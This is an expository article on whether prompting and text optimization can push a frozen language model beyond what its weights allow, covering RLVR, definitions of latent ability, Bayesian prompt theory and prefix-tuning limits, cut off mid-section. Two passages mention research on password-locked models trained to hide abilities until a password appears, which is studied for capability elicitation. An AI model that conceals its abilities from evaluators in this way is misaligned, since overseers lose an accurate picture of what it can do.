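# Can changing the text around a language model take it beyond what its weights can do? The ceiling argument for prompting and reinforcement learning

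## What does the ceiling argument claim, and is it more than a truism?

The ceiling argument is the objection that prompting, and every other method that improves a language model by changing the text around it, can only bring out abilities the model already has, so no wording can raise the limit set by the model. Critics make a parallel objection to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards the successful attempts. They hold that this training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. Both objections matter to developers deciding whether to rewrite text or train the model, and to evaluators who want to know what other people could get a system to do and so need to know how much of its ability ordinary use doesn't reveal.

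### Weights, text and a notation for both

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the response is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. Current models have billions of weights. Pretraining sets them first, through next-token prediction on terabytes of text, and then fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning adjust them. Developers usually don't change a model's weights after deploying it, and a model whose weights are fixed is called frozen.

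A deployed model reads more than the user's question. Developers put instructions and worked examples before the question (the prompt), and many systems add notes from earlier sessions or documents returned by a search. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles this material, runs the tools the model calls and controls what happens to its outputs. All of this together is the text layer, which includes the harness because code is also text that a programmer can revise without changing the model's weights.

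Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

y ~ π_θ(y | x, φ)

Here x is the query, y the response, θ the weights and φ the text layer, including the harness. The line means that the system samples its response from a probability distribution π that depends on θ, x and φ. Given a reward r(x, y), such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward over a set of tasks is a function J(θ, φ). Training raises J by changing θ, while text optimization raises it by repeatedly revising φ based on a measured score.

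Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works on θ. For each query the model produces a group of rollouts, that is, complete attempts, and an automatic checker scores them. In the version that Tiwari and colleagues use, rollout i then gets an "advantage" (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The algorithm shifts the weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. Meanwhile φ stays at some generic system prompt. One consequence of the formula feeds the suspicion against reinforcement learning: if every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero, and the group has no effect on the weights.

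GEPA, the text optimizer in the same experiments, does not change θ. It keeps a population of prompts, runs the model with them and passes the rollouts to a second, frozen model. This second model criticizes the rollouts in plain language and proposes revised prompts. GEPA keeps the prompts that do best on different parts of the task set, even if another prompt has a better average. The revising model reads the reasoning, tool calls and error messages in each rollout, whereas the RLVR update uses a single number per rollout.

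### Lee's reply to the objection

In *We Should Take Text Optimization More Seriously* (June 2026), the machine-learning researcher Yoonho Lee reports that a low opinion of prompting is common among his colleagues, which he sums up as "real learning happens in the weights". He thinks they are wrong, and that changes to the text layer play the same functional role as gradient updates to weights. One objection to his view is the ceiling argument, that text can only elicit what is latent in a fixed model, so no amount of rewriting can supply a missing ability. In the notation above, the optimizer searches over φ while θ stays fixed, so it can never score higher than max_φ J(θ, φ), a value that was set when training stopped.

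Lee concedes that a weak model limits what text can achieve. But he points out that people make the same objection to reinforcement learning, and few of them conclude that it is a waste of time. He adds in a footnote that the claim about reinforcement learning is disputed.

The footnote matters more than its position suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one group of studies which find that RLVR narrows the range of a model's attempts, so that the trained model often solves fewer problems than its base model (the model before this training) when both get many tries. Other studies, some of them on synthetic tasks, find large gains on the same measure, and Wang and colleagues side with these. If they are right, the comparison between prompting and reinforcement learning works against Lee. Reinforcement learning changes the weights θ, so it could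 logically take the model above the old maximum, max_φ J(θ, φ), which by definition no prompt can exceed while the weights are fixed. The comparison does show that a researcher is inconsistent if he praises reinforcement learning but dismisses prompting for a fault he believes both share, but it gives no reason to think that text can go as far as training can.

Lee's next argument, which doesn't rely on reinforcement learning, is that text optimization can be useful without creating any new latent capability. Suppose a model completes a task in one attempt out of ten with a plain prompt and in nine out of ten with a better one. The model had the ability all along, on any reasonable account, but the user now has a tool that works instead of one that mostly failed. So the ceiling argument can be correct without being a reason not to optimize the text.

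Lee regards the practical question as how much headroom remains. Headroom is the difference between the best the weights can do with any text and what the deployed system does, or max_φ J(θ, φ) − J(θ, φ₀), where φ₀ is the text layer now in use. The ceiling matters in practice only when the system is close to it, because further work on prompts then has little to gain. Nobody can compute the maximum, since that would require searching all possible texts, but every better prompt raises the known lower bound on it. The amount of headroom in working systems therefore has to be studied by experiment, and experiments can show that headroom exists much more easily than they can show that it is gone.

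### Four things that "latent" can mean

The objection and the reply both depend on the meaning of "latent", a word researchers use in at least four senses. Each sense implies a different test for whether an ability is latent, so the evidence that could count against the ceiling argument also differs.

| Sense | A model has the latent ability if | What would refute the ceiling argument |
|---|---|---|
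| Some input | some text exists that makes the model show the behaviour | nothing could |
| Feasible sampling | the behaviour turns up within an affordable number of attempts under an ordinary prompt | text that solves problems on which the model failed in every one of those attempts |
| Light fine-tuning | a small amount of training brings the behaviour out | text that produces a behaviour which such training cannot |
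| Few bits | the model needs very little added information to show the behaviour | text whose gains depend on a large amount of information, with no short substitute |

In the "some input" sense, the ceiling argument is true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. If a piece of text makes a frozen model do something, then an input exists that makes the model do it, and the ability was latent. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines an ability as latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activations) can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under these definitions, "prompting only elicits latent abilities" is a tautology.

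The same sense is also too broad. Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, so even a model with random weights will produce a correct proof once in some astronomically large number of tries. A definition therefore has to require reliable success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* does this by requiring average performance to stay above a baseline and to hold up under small changes of wording. But a prompt that contains the finished proof and an instruction to copy it can also meet this requirement, so any model that copies well would have the latent ability to prove every theorem whose proof fits into its input.

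Researchers can make the idea measurable by restricting the inputs. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts an answer as latent knowledge if the model gives it in response to at least one paraphrase of the question, and compares this with the answers the model gives reliably across paraphrases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was widest for moderately capable models and narrower, but still present, for the strongest ones. A fair paraphrase does not give away the answer, so the gap is evidence of ability that the original wording did not elicit.

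In the "feasible sampling" sense, what a model can do depends on whether it succeeds within a limited number of attempts, rather than on whether a suitable input exists. Wang and colleagues define this sense through P_θ(q), the probability that a single attempt at problem q succeeds. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is then 1 − (1 − P_θ(q))^k. Its average over a set of problems is the expected pass@k, the standard measure in the dispute over reinforcement learning. If 128 attempts bring no success, Wang and colleagues count the model as incapable of the problem, because the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, then puts the true success rate below about 3/128, or 0.023, with 95% confidence. If the rate is at least 1/8, they count the problem as feasible, since eight attempts will bring at least one success on average. They treat anything in between as transitional.

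These are sampling budgets more than facts about the weights, as one of their own examples shows. If a problem has five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. That is well inside the region Wang and colleagues label incapable. Yet 128 attempts would produce at least one correct solution about 27% of the time, and 2,000 attempts would do so more than 99% of the time. Anyone who can run 2,000 attempts and has a checker to pick out the correct ones can therefore use the ability.

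Still, the ceiling argument becomes testable if the sampling budget is fixed in advance. A researcher could sample a model 128 times per problem under a plain prompt, set aside the problems it never solves, optimize the text on other problems, and count how many of the set-aside problems the model solves with the new text. If the argument holds in this sense, the count will stay near zero. But it could be higher, because a prompt that raises the success rate on each of the five steps from 30% to 70% raises the rate for the whole chain to about 17%, which is above the threshold for feasible problems. The arithmetic is the same whether the improvement comes from new text or new weights.

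The abstract of *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* gives evidence for the "light fine-tuning" sense of "latent". Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred numbers seem too few to hold a skill such as reading comprehension, so the training probably activates abilities the model already has. A prompt may not be able to do the same. Some abilities might appear after slight training but under no prompt that anyone has found, and these would be latent in the fine-tuning sense without being proven latent in the prompting sense. "Light" is also imprecise. A thousand training examples are few compared with a pretraining corpus, but they can contain a lot of information, and without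 a unit of measurement nobody can say when fine-tuning is teaching the model an ability rather than bringing out one it had.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The "few bits" sense supplies the unit. It grew out of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). The hypothesis holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches the model which formats to use with users. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from online sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote nearly all of the rest themselves.

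Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated the model's answers as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of the model's answers and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt.

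This is good evidence about an assistant's manner but weaker evidence about its "capabilities", because readers who compare answers to requests for advice or a recipe mostly judge how helpful the answers look, and ties count in the model's favour. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) complained in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* that studies of this kind show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but leave open how far alignment is superficial. Other critics took the hypothesis to predict that fine-tuning on more than a handful of examples would bring no further gains, and found that performance on many tasks kept rising with more data. Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "capabilities" or "superficial".

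Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. Let T be a task, δ a target score and P a computer program. The complexity of the task, given a model with weights θ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to those weights:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

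A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, since it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If it can use a pretrained model, it may only need to load the weights and add a few instructions. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks of practical interest are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

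The definition measures prompting and training on the same scale, program length. A program can store a prompt, a set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a set of additional weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the Python script and its data, after using the model itself to compress the data. They don't count standard software libraries or the search that found the program. Excluding the search matters for text optimization, because an optimizer may use thousands of rollouts to find a one-paragraph prompt, and only the prompt is counted. No procedure can compute the shortest program in general, so all their figures are upper bounds.

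Some of the bounds are very low. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly used prompting. If this one did too, the script accounts for 3,704 bits and the compressed prompt for about 650. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long, and even the largest programs did not improve much on that.

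Other bounds are high. Across all the methods in the study, the pretrained SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the space needed to write out all three billion weights, and an ability that needs a program this long is hardly latent. The bound is probably very loose, though. The same paper puts the compressed training data for this task at 3 × 10⁷ bits, and a program that stored the data and repeated the training should produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

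Training changes how long a program a model needs to reach a given score. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K under any method, compared with 67.6% after pretraining, which bears out Lee's concession about weak models. After post-training (the stages that follow pretraining, here fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), programs longer than about 10⁴ bits brought almost no further improvement, because post-training had already put the needed information into the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that both model families' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and for their instruction-following benchmark, which could explain part of the effect.

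A related line of work counts the bits that enter the weights during fine-tuning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the measure as the length of the training labels when encoded one after another by a model that learns as it goes, minus their length when encoded by the finished model. Random labels score near zero because learning them doesn't help the model predict new cases. *Bits That Count* applies the measure and finds that when a model already has an ability, a few bits, sometimes from a single example, can unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more bits. If this holds up, whether an ability is "latent" can be measured rather than left to judgment, at least for fine-tuning.

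On this scale, part of the ceiling argument is still true by definition. Any short prompt that works is itself a short program, so it proves that the ability took few bits to bring out. But only experiments can show what score a model can reach with a given number of bits, and how much more bits would raise it. The assumption that text always works by adding little information also needs testing. A long manual for an unfamiliar programming language contains far more information than a password does, and if no short text can replace it, the model did not have the ability in the "few bits" sense before it was given the manual.

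### How much a prompt can carry

A prompt's length and the size of the model's vocabulary limit how many bits the prompt can hold. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each position in the prompt is a choice among 100,000 possibilities and carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore carries at most 16,600 bits, or about 2 kilobytes, and a prompt of a million tokens carries at most about 2 megabytes. A model of 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes, which is nearly eight million times as much as the 1,000-token prompt.

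Both figures in the comparison are upper limits. Readable text is far more predictable than a random string of tokens, which is why Vergara-Browne and colleagues could store their prompts in so few bits. Weights are somewhat redundant too, and ordinary file compression shrank the three models in their study by about a fifth. Neither correction is large enough to close the gap.

The count puts a strict bound on what a prompt can store. A table of 20,000 yes-or-no facts, settled by coin flips and absent from the model's training data, can be filled in 2^20,000 ways, but there are only about 2^16,600 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. If the weights are fixed and the responses are deterministic, each prompt leads to one set of answers. So for most tables, no prompt of that length can make the model answer every question correctly, however it is worded.

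No such bound applies to what a prompt can trigger. A prompt selects one of the behaviours that the weights make possible, and even a very short prompt can select an arbitrarily complicated one. For example, in *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide certain abilities until the input contains a password. Training put the skill into the weights, and the few tokens of the password only select it. The comparison of 2 kilobytes with 16 gigabytes therefore bounds the new information in a prompt, but does not determine how much a prompt can change what the model does.

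It also covers only one fixed prompt. A harness can search a database of any size and give the model a different thousand tokens for each question, so the text layer can store far more than the model reads at one time.

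## What can the best possible prompt make a fixed model do?

The behaviours a prompt can select in a frozen model depend on what training put into the weights. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) works out this dependence for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly, and tests the theory on small networks that predict coin flips. Predicting coin flips is very different from modelling language, but researchers can calculate the best possible prediction exactly and measure how far a prompted model falls short of it.

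### A prompt as evidence about the task

Genewein and colleagues treat pretraining data as a mixture of tasks. A task here is a probability distribution over sequences, such as the flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. To make a training sequence, a generator draws a task τ with probability P(τ) and then draws the tokens from that task. The network sees the tokens but not τ, and training penalises it by −log p when it gave probability p to the token that came next. Among predictors that don't know τ, the one with the lowest average penalty is the Bayesian mixture:

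P(next | text so far) = Σ_τ P(next | text so far, τ) × P(τ | text so far)

The mixture averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each task τ by its probability given the text so far. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to P(τ) × P(text so far | τ). A large enough network, trained for long enough, makes nearly the same predictions as the mixture. It then adapts to each new sequence as it reads, although its weights stay fixed.

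On this account, a prompt is evidence about which task the input belongs to. Tokens placed before the input raise the share of the tasks likely to have produced them and lower the share of the others, but they cannot add a task to the sum or change any task's predictions.

A near-perfect prompt therefore exists for any single task that pretraining gave a probability above zero. A long enough prefix of ordinary tokens concentrates nearly all the probability on that task, and the model then predicts about as well as one built for it.

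Suppose, for example, that a model has trained on coins of every bias, all equally likely. After a prefix of a heads and b tails, the ideal model predicts heads with probability

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

With no prefix, the model's predicted probability of heads is 1/2. Three tails bring it to 1/5, which is right for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time (a "0.2 coin"), but a single head would then move it to 2/6, or about 0.33. A prefix of 199 heads and 799 tails also gives 0.2, and one more head moves it only to 201/1001, or about 0.201. So roughly a thousand flips are enough to make the model predict almost exactly as it should for a 0.2 coin.

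Prompting can fail if the target is substantially new, meaning that it requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. Bayes' rule multiplies a task's initial probability by how well it fits the evidence, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the prompt. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) study a model pretrained only on coins with a 0.2 or 0.7 chance of heads, where the target is a coin with a 0.6 chance. A prefix can bring the first prediction close to 0.6 by giving the 0.7 coin a probability of about 80%. But flips of the 0.6 coin fit the 0.7 coin much better than the 0.2 coin, so the prediction drifts towards 0.7 as the model sees more flips. A model trained on biases drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1 would not have this problem, even if none of them was exactly 0.6. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell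 what counts as substantially new for a large language model, because its mixture of pretraining tasks is known only implicitly.

### Why no prefix produces a mixture of two coins

There may also be no perfect prompt when the target is a mixture of tasks, even if pretraining covered every one of them. For example, suppose a generator picks one of two coins with equal probability and flips it repeatedly. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Before the first flip, the right prediction for heads is 0.5. One head raises the probability that the generator picked the 0.8 coin from 1/2 to 4/5, so the right prediction becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads in a row, the generator almost certainly picked the 0.8 coin, and the right prediction is just under 0.80.

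We now look for a prefix that makes the model trained on every bias predict in the same way. The model's first prediction after the prefix is 0.5 only if a = b. The formula then gives (a + 2)/(2a + 3) after one head and (a + 11)/(2a + 12) after ten.

| Flips after the prefix | Right prediction | No prefix | Prefix of 2 heads, 2 tails | Prefix of 10 heads, 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
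| One head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Ten heads | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

No prefix can make the model predict both 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten. It comes closest to 0.68 without a prefix, but predicting 0.80 requires a = b of about 2.3.

The two-coin target puts half the probability on a bias of 0.2, half on 0.8 and none in between. After any prefix of coin flips, this model's distribution over the bias has a single peak, which narrows as the prefix gets longer. The variance of that distribution is at most 1/(4n) after n flips. The target's variance is 0.09, already above the model's 0.083 with no prefix, so every balanced prefix moves the model's variance further from the target's.

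This limit depends on the pretraining mixture. If the model had been pretrained only on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins in equal numbers, it would make the right predictions with no prefix. Genewein and colleagues also construct a mixture, which they call artificial, where the prefix works as a program that describes the desired combination of coins. With that mixture, a prefix exists for any combination that a program can describe. A language model may be somewhat closer to this case than a coin predictor is, because a user can write that the coin is one of two with equal chances, and the model may have learned from textbooks how to use such a description. In the theory's terms, following the description would then have been one of its pretraining tasks.

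### Tuned vectors against tuned weights

Genewein and colleagues trained two small networks on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias. One was a transformer, the design behind current language models, with a single attention layer. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The researchers then adapted each network to a target, either by finding a six-position prefix or by changing weights, and tested its predictions on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips.

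They could try all 64 possible prefixes made of real tokens. They also tuned soft prompts. A network first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers (128 in these networks). A soft prompt is a series of vectors that replaces token embeddings. Gradient descent tunes these vectors while the weights stay fixed, and the resulting vectors usually match no token's embedding.

On the 0.2 coin, the soft prompt made both networks predict as well as possible over the 50 flips used in tuning, and only slightly worse up to 200 flips. None of the 64 real prefixes did this, nor did two other kinds of tuned input. The formula shows why six flips are too few. The first prediction is 0.125 after six tails and 0.25 after one head and five tails, and a few more flips would change either one a lot. A longer prefix of real tokens would do better, as the theory requires, so the experiment shows how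 much more a soft prompt can fit into six positions than real tokens can.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a similar advantage in a real language model, LLaMA-7B. When they prompted it with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they varied a single tuned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, even without an exhaustive search.

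On the two-coin mixture, no prefix of any kind reached the best possible predictions. The soft prompt improved on the unprompted networks, but lengthening it from six vectors to 25 made little difference. Training all the weights did reach the optimum, as did LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to some of the transformer's weight matrices. The soft prompts' failure does not follow from the Bayesian proof, which covers only real tokens.

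Genewein and colleagues also tuned soft prompts for networks with random weights. The untrained transformer came close to the best possible predictions for the two-coin mixture and for coins of every bias, although its predictions got worse quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. Tuning hardly helped the untrained LSTM. Because a soft prompt can work this well on a transformer that has learned nothing, success with a soft prompt is weak evidence that pretraining supplied the ability.

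### What a prefix cannot change in attention

Petrov and colleagues examine how the transformer's mechanism limits prompting. They study prefix-tuning, which supplies tuned vectors at every layer of the network, whereas a soft prompt supplies them only at the input. Any text prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and any soft prompt has an equivalent prefix of this kind, so a text prompt cannot do anything that such a prefix cannot.

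The limit comes from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. At each position i, an attention head divides its attention among the positions it can read. The shares A_ij add up to 1, and the head outputs an average of vectors computed from those positions, weighted by the shares. If a one-vector prefix receives the share s, the share left for a content position j is

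A′_ij = (1 − s) × A_ij

Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its attention to one word and 20% to another. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them 30% and 10%, which is still a ratio of three to one. The head's output becomes s·v + (1 − s)·t, where s is the share of attention the prefix takes, v is a vector that depends only on the prefix, and t is the output without the prefix. The prefix can therefore mix a fixed vector into the output, but it cannot change how the remaining attention is divided among the content words. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the weights that determine the ratio.

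The proof holds within one layer if the content entering it is the same. Deeper layers receive content the prefix has already altered, so even the ratios can change there. Petrov and colleagues show that, in a simplified two-layer model, these changes are still more restricted than those training can make. The prefix adds terms to the attention score between two positions, but each term depends on only one of them, whereas training can change how the two interact.

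They then tested the argument on small transformers. One with a single layer and a single head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix achieved 0%. Another model was trained on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two) without being told which one to do, so it performed each about a quarter of the time. A one-vector prefix could make this model perform any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

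Prefixes could also combine skills. A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks had never sorted numbers and then added one to each, but a prefix of 12 vectors got it to do so with 93% accuracy. A prefix of the same size reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each number occurs. To check whether the prefix was too small, Petrov and colleagues used a four-layer model and gave LoRA as many trainable parameters as the prefix. LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while the prefix scored 0%.

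The researchers acknowledge that these are toy models, and how far the limits apply to large pretrained transformers is an open question. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably alter the attention patterns of real language models, especially when the prefix is long relative to the input, but still perform badly. It concludes that prefixes are not held back by an inability to affect attention. This finding is compatible with the proof, because a prefix that takes a large share of the attention changes the overall pattern even if the ratios within a layer stay the same. But it weakens the case that the theorem explains why prefixes fail in practice.

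### Transformers that a prompt can make do anything

Several proofs seem to contradict these limits. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head, given a suitable prefix, can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere (the set of all vectors of length 1) to any desired precision. Each prefix vector marks a point on the sphere and carries the output wanted there. The head combines these outputs, and those from points nearest the input count most. In effect, the prefix stores a table of the function's values, and the weights only look up entries and interpolate between them. This needs no new attention pattern, so the theorem does not contradict the earlier limits.

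The weights in this proof are, in the paper's words, "constructed rather than trained". The prefix can also be enormous. The bound on its length grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the permitted error and m is the dimension of the sphere. The theorem requires m to be at least 8, so halving the error multiplies the bound by at least 2³⁷⁸, which is more than 10¹¹³. Much shorter prefixes might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a prefix of realistic length will work.

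The earlier *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) restricts inputs and outputs to a finite grid, on which there are only finitely many functions, and builds a "meta-transformer" whose weights encode all of them. The prompt only has to select one. This construction therefore puts the knowledge in the weights, whereas the later theorem reaches nearly the same conclusion with the knowledge in the prompt.

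*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt. This transformer also achieves nearly the same complexity bounds as the class of all transformers of unlimited size. The prompt acts as a program, and the transformer acts as the computer that runs it. There are infinitely many computable functions but only finitely many prompts below any given length, so for any given context window, some functions need prompts too long to fit.

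All three results establish that some set of weights exists for which every function in a large class has a prompt. The ceiling argument is about the particular weights produced by next-token prediction on a corpus. A trained language model might contain something like the interpolator or the general-purpose computer in these proofs, but the theorems give no reason to think it does. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) likewise object that earlier work doesn't guarantee that training will find such weights or come near them.

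Hsu and Lai avoid the problem by using random weights. They prove that almost every random one-layer transformer can approximate any function of a given degree of smoothness with a suitable soft prompt for that function. They build the prompt from n sample values of the function by solving linear equations that involve the transformer's weights. The attention layer then computes a standard statistical estimator, an average of the samples that gives the most weight to those nearest the query. For functions that change at a bounded rate over a space of d dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). With ten dimensions, cutting the squared error to a tenth requires a prompt about a million times as long.

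This result does not depend on specially designed weights. But if almost any random weights work, everything specific to the task came from the prompt, so the theorem cannot show what pretraining put into a model. The theorem also requires soft prompts, whose vectors can hold far more than the roughly 17 bits a real token carries. Users who can only type text cannot enter these vectors.

### What written steps add

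Turing completeness depends on letting the transformer write before it answers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and within each layer it processes all positions in parallel. A single pass therefore allows only a fixed number of sequential operations, however long the input is. But the model makes a new pass for every token it writes, and each pass can build on the results of the earlier ones.

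The standard example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any bit changes the answer. A head that spreads its attention over n positions gives each a share of about 1/n, so changing one bit shifts its output by only about 1/n. If the rest of the network can magnify differences by at most a fixed factor, the network's outputs for odd and even strings get closer together as the strings get longer, and its predictions approach 50:50.

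Carefully designed weights can get around this, for instance by using a normalisation step to magnify tiny differences, so some transformers can compute parity in one pass. Ordinary training tends not to find such weights. A harder task of the same kind is tracking the order of five cards through a long series of shuffles. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that no transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can do this in one pass for every number of shuffles.

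Parity becomes easy when the model writes out its steps. For the string 1011, it writes the running parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. At each step it compares the last digit it wrote with the next input bit, and writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each step takes the same amount of work however long the string is, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can repeat it until the context runs out of room. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) similarly uses the sequential nature of transformers to prove that they can emulate deep neural networks.

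A prompt that asks for the running parity can therefore get the right answer from a frozen model that would fail if it had to answer immediately. The text layer φ also determines how much the model may write, so the ceiling max_φ J(θ, φ) can be far higher over prompts that allow thousands of tokens of working than over prompts that demand an immediate answer. The model must still be able to do each single step reliably with its fixed weights. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only 37% of the time, compared with about 90% at 99.99%.

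The coin networks, however, had to predict each flip in a single pass and had never seen a written calculation. A language model could in principle write out the odds for the two coins and compute the right prediction, so the fact that prefixes failed on the coin mixture does not directly imply that they would fail on models that can reason in text.

### Prompts that exist and prompts that search can find

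The universality proofs build their prompts from a full description of the desired behaviour, so whoever writes the prompt must already have a program for the function or a large sample of its values. Petrov and colleagues remark in their first paper that anyone with a table of the right response to every input would not need a learning algorithm.

Finding a prompt is much easier when the target is a single pretraining task, because examples of the task can serve as the prompt, though they are often not the best one. In one experiment by Wenliang and colleagues, pretraining contains equal proportions of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.7, and the prompt should make the model predict flips of the 0.7 coin. A typical sample of ten flips from that coin has seven heads and three tails, and leaves a probability of about 0.003 on the 0.2 coin. Ten heads leave less than 0.000004,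 because every tail is evidence for the 0.2 coin. The best prompt is all heads, which the 0.7 coin would produce less than 3% of the time. Someone who knew the target but not the pretraining mixture would have no reason to try it.

Wenliang and colleagues also tested whether search finds the best prompt when it has to judge prompts on a limited sample from the target task. They tried every prompt up to a maximum length, so the search could not miss any candidates. With prompts of up to five flips, it mostly found the true optimum when the sample sequences were long. With prompts of up to ten flips and a transformer as the predictor, it often did not, even with large samples. Many prompts scored almost the same, so random variation in the sample determined which one ranked first. Picking a near-optimal prompt instead of the best one barely lowers performance, but it means the winning prompt's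 wording is poor evidence of why it works.

Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, and an optimizer such as GEPA makes progress only if some of the prompts it tries score better than others. The password-locked models of Hofstätter and colleagues show how this can fail. If the password were five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10²⁵ candidates, and if a nearly correct guess scored no better than any other wrong guess, the optimizer could not use the scores to get closer to the password.

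Soft prompts make the search easier because gradient descent can adjust their numbers gradually, but this requires access to the model's internals. Even then, the result can fall short of what is possible. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, found that performance rose with prefix length up to 200 vectors for summarisation and 10 for describing tables, then fell slightly. A longer prefix can express at least as much as a shorter one, so the decline must come from the tuning or from overfitting to the training examples. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) similarly notes that the approximation guarantees of the universality theorem for prefixes do not imply that a suitable prefix can be learned in practice.

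In the two-coin experiment, the researchers knew from the theory that no prefix of real tokens could work, so they had no reason to keep looking for one. No comparable proof is available for a deployed language model and an everyday task. If an optimizer fails on such a task, the weights may lack the ability, or the optimizer may never have tried a prompt that would bring it out.

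## Can text give a model something its weights do not contain?

An optimizer that searches over wordings is meant to bring out what the weights already contain. But text can also add material that the weights lack, such as a company's price list or the rules of a game invented yesterday. How well the ceiling argument holds in these cases depends on whether the text supplies facts, procedures or basic skills.

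Text can give a model new facts. If the prompt contains a price list, the model can quote prices it would never have guessed. A model may also be able to follow an unfamiliar procedure, such as a method for settling an insurance claim, if it can already do each step. But a manual can hardly teach basic skills, such as understanding the language, applying a rule to a case and keeping track of intermediate results, because the model needs these skills to use any text, including the manual. The ceiling argument therefore fails for facts and is strongest for basic skills, and most of the dispute is about procedures.

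### Does a prompt locate a task or teach one?

In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by material in its input, without any change to its weights. Typically, the prompt contains a few worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. On one account, the examples only help the model locate a task it learned in pretraining, while on the other, the model learns the task from them.

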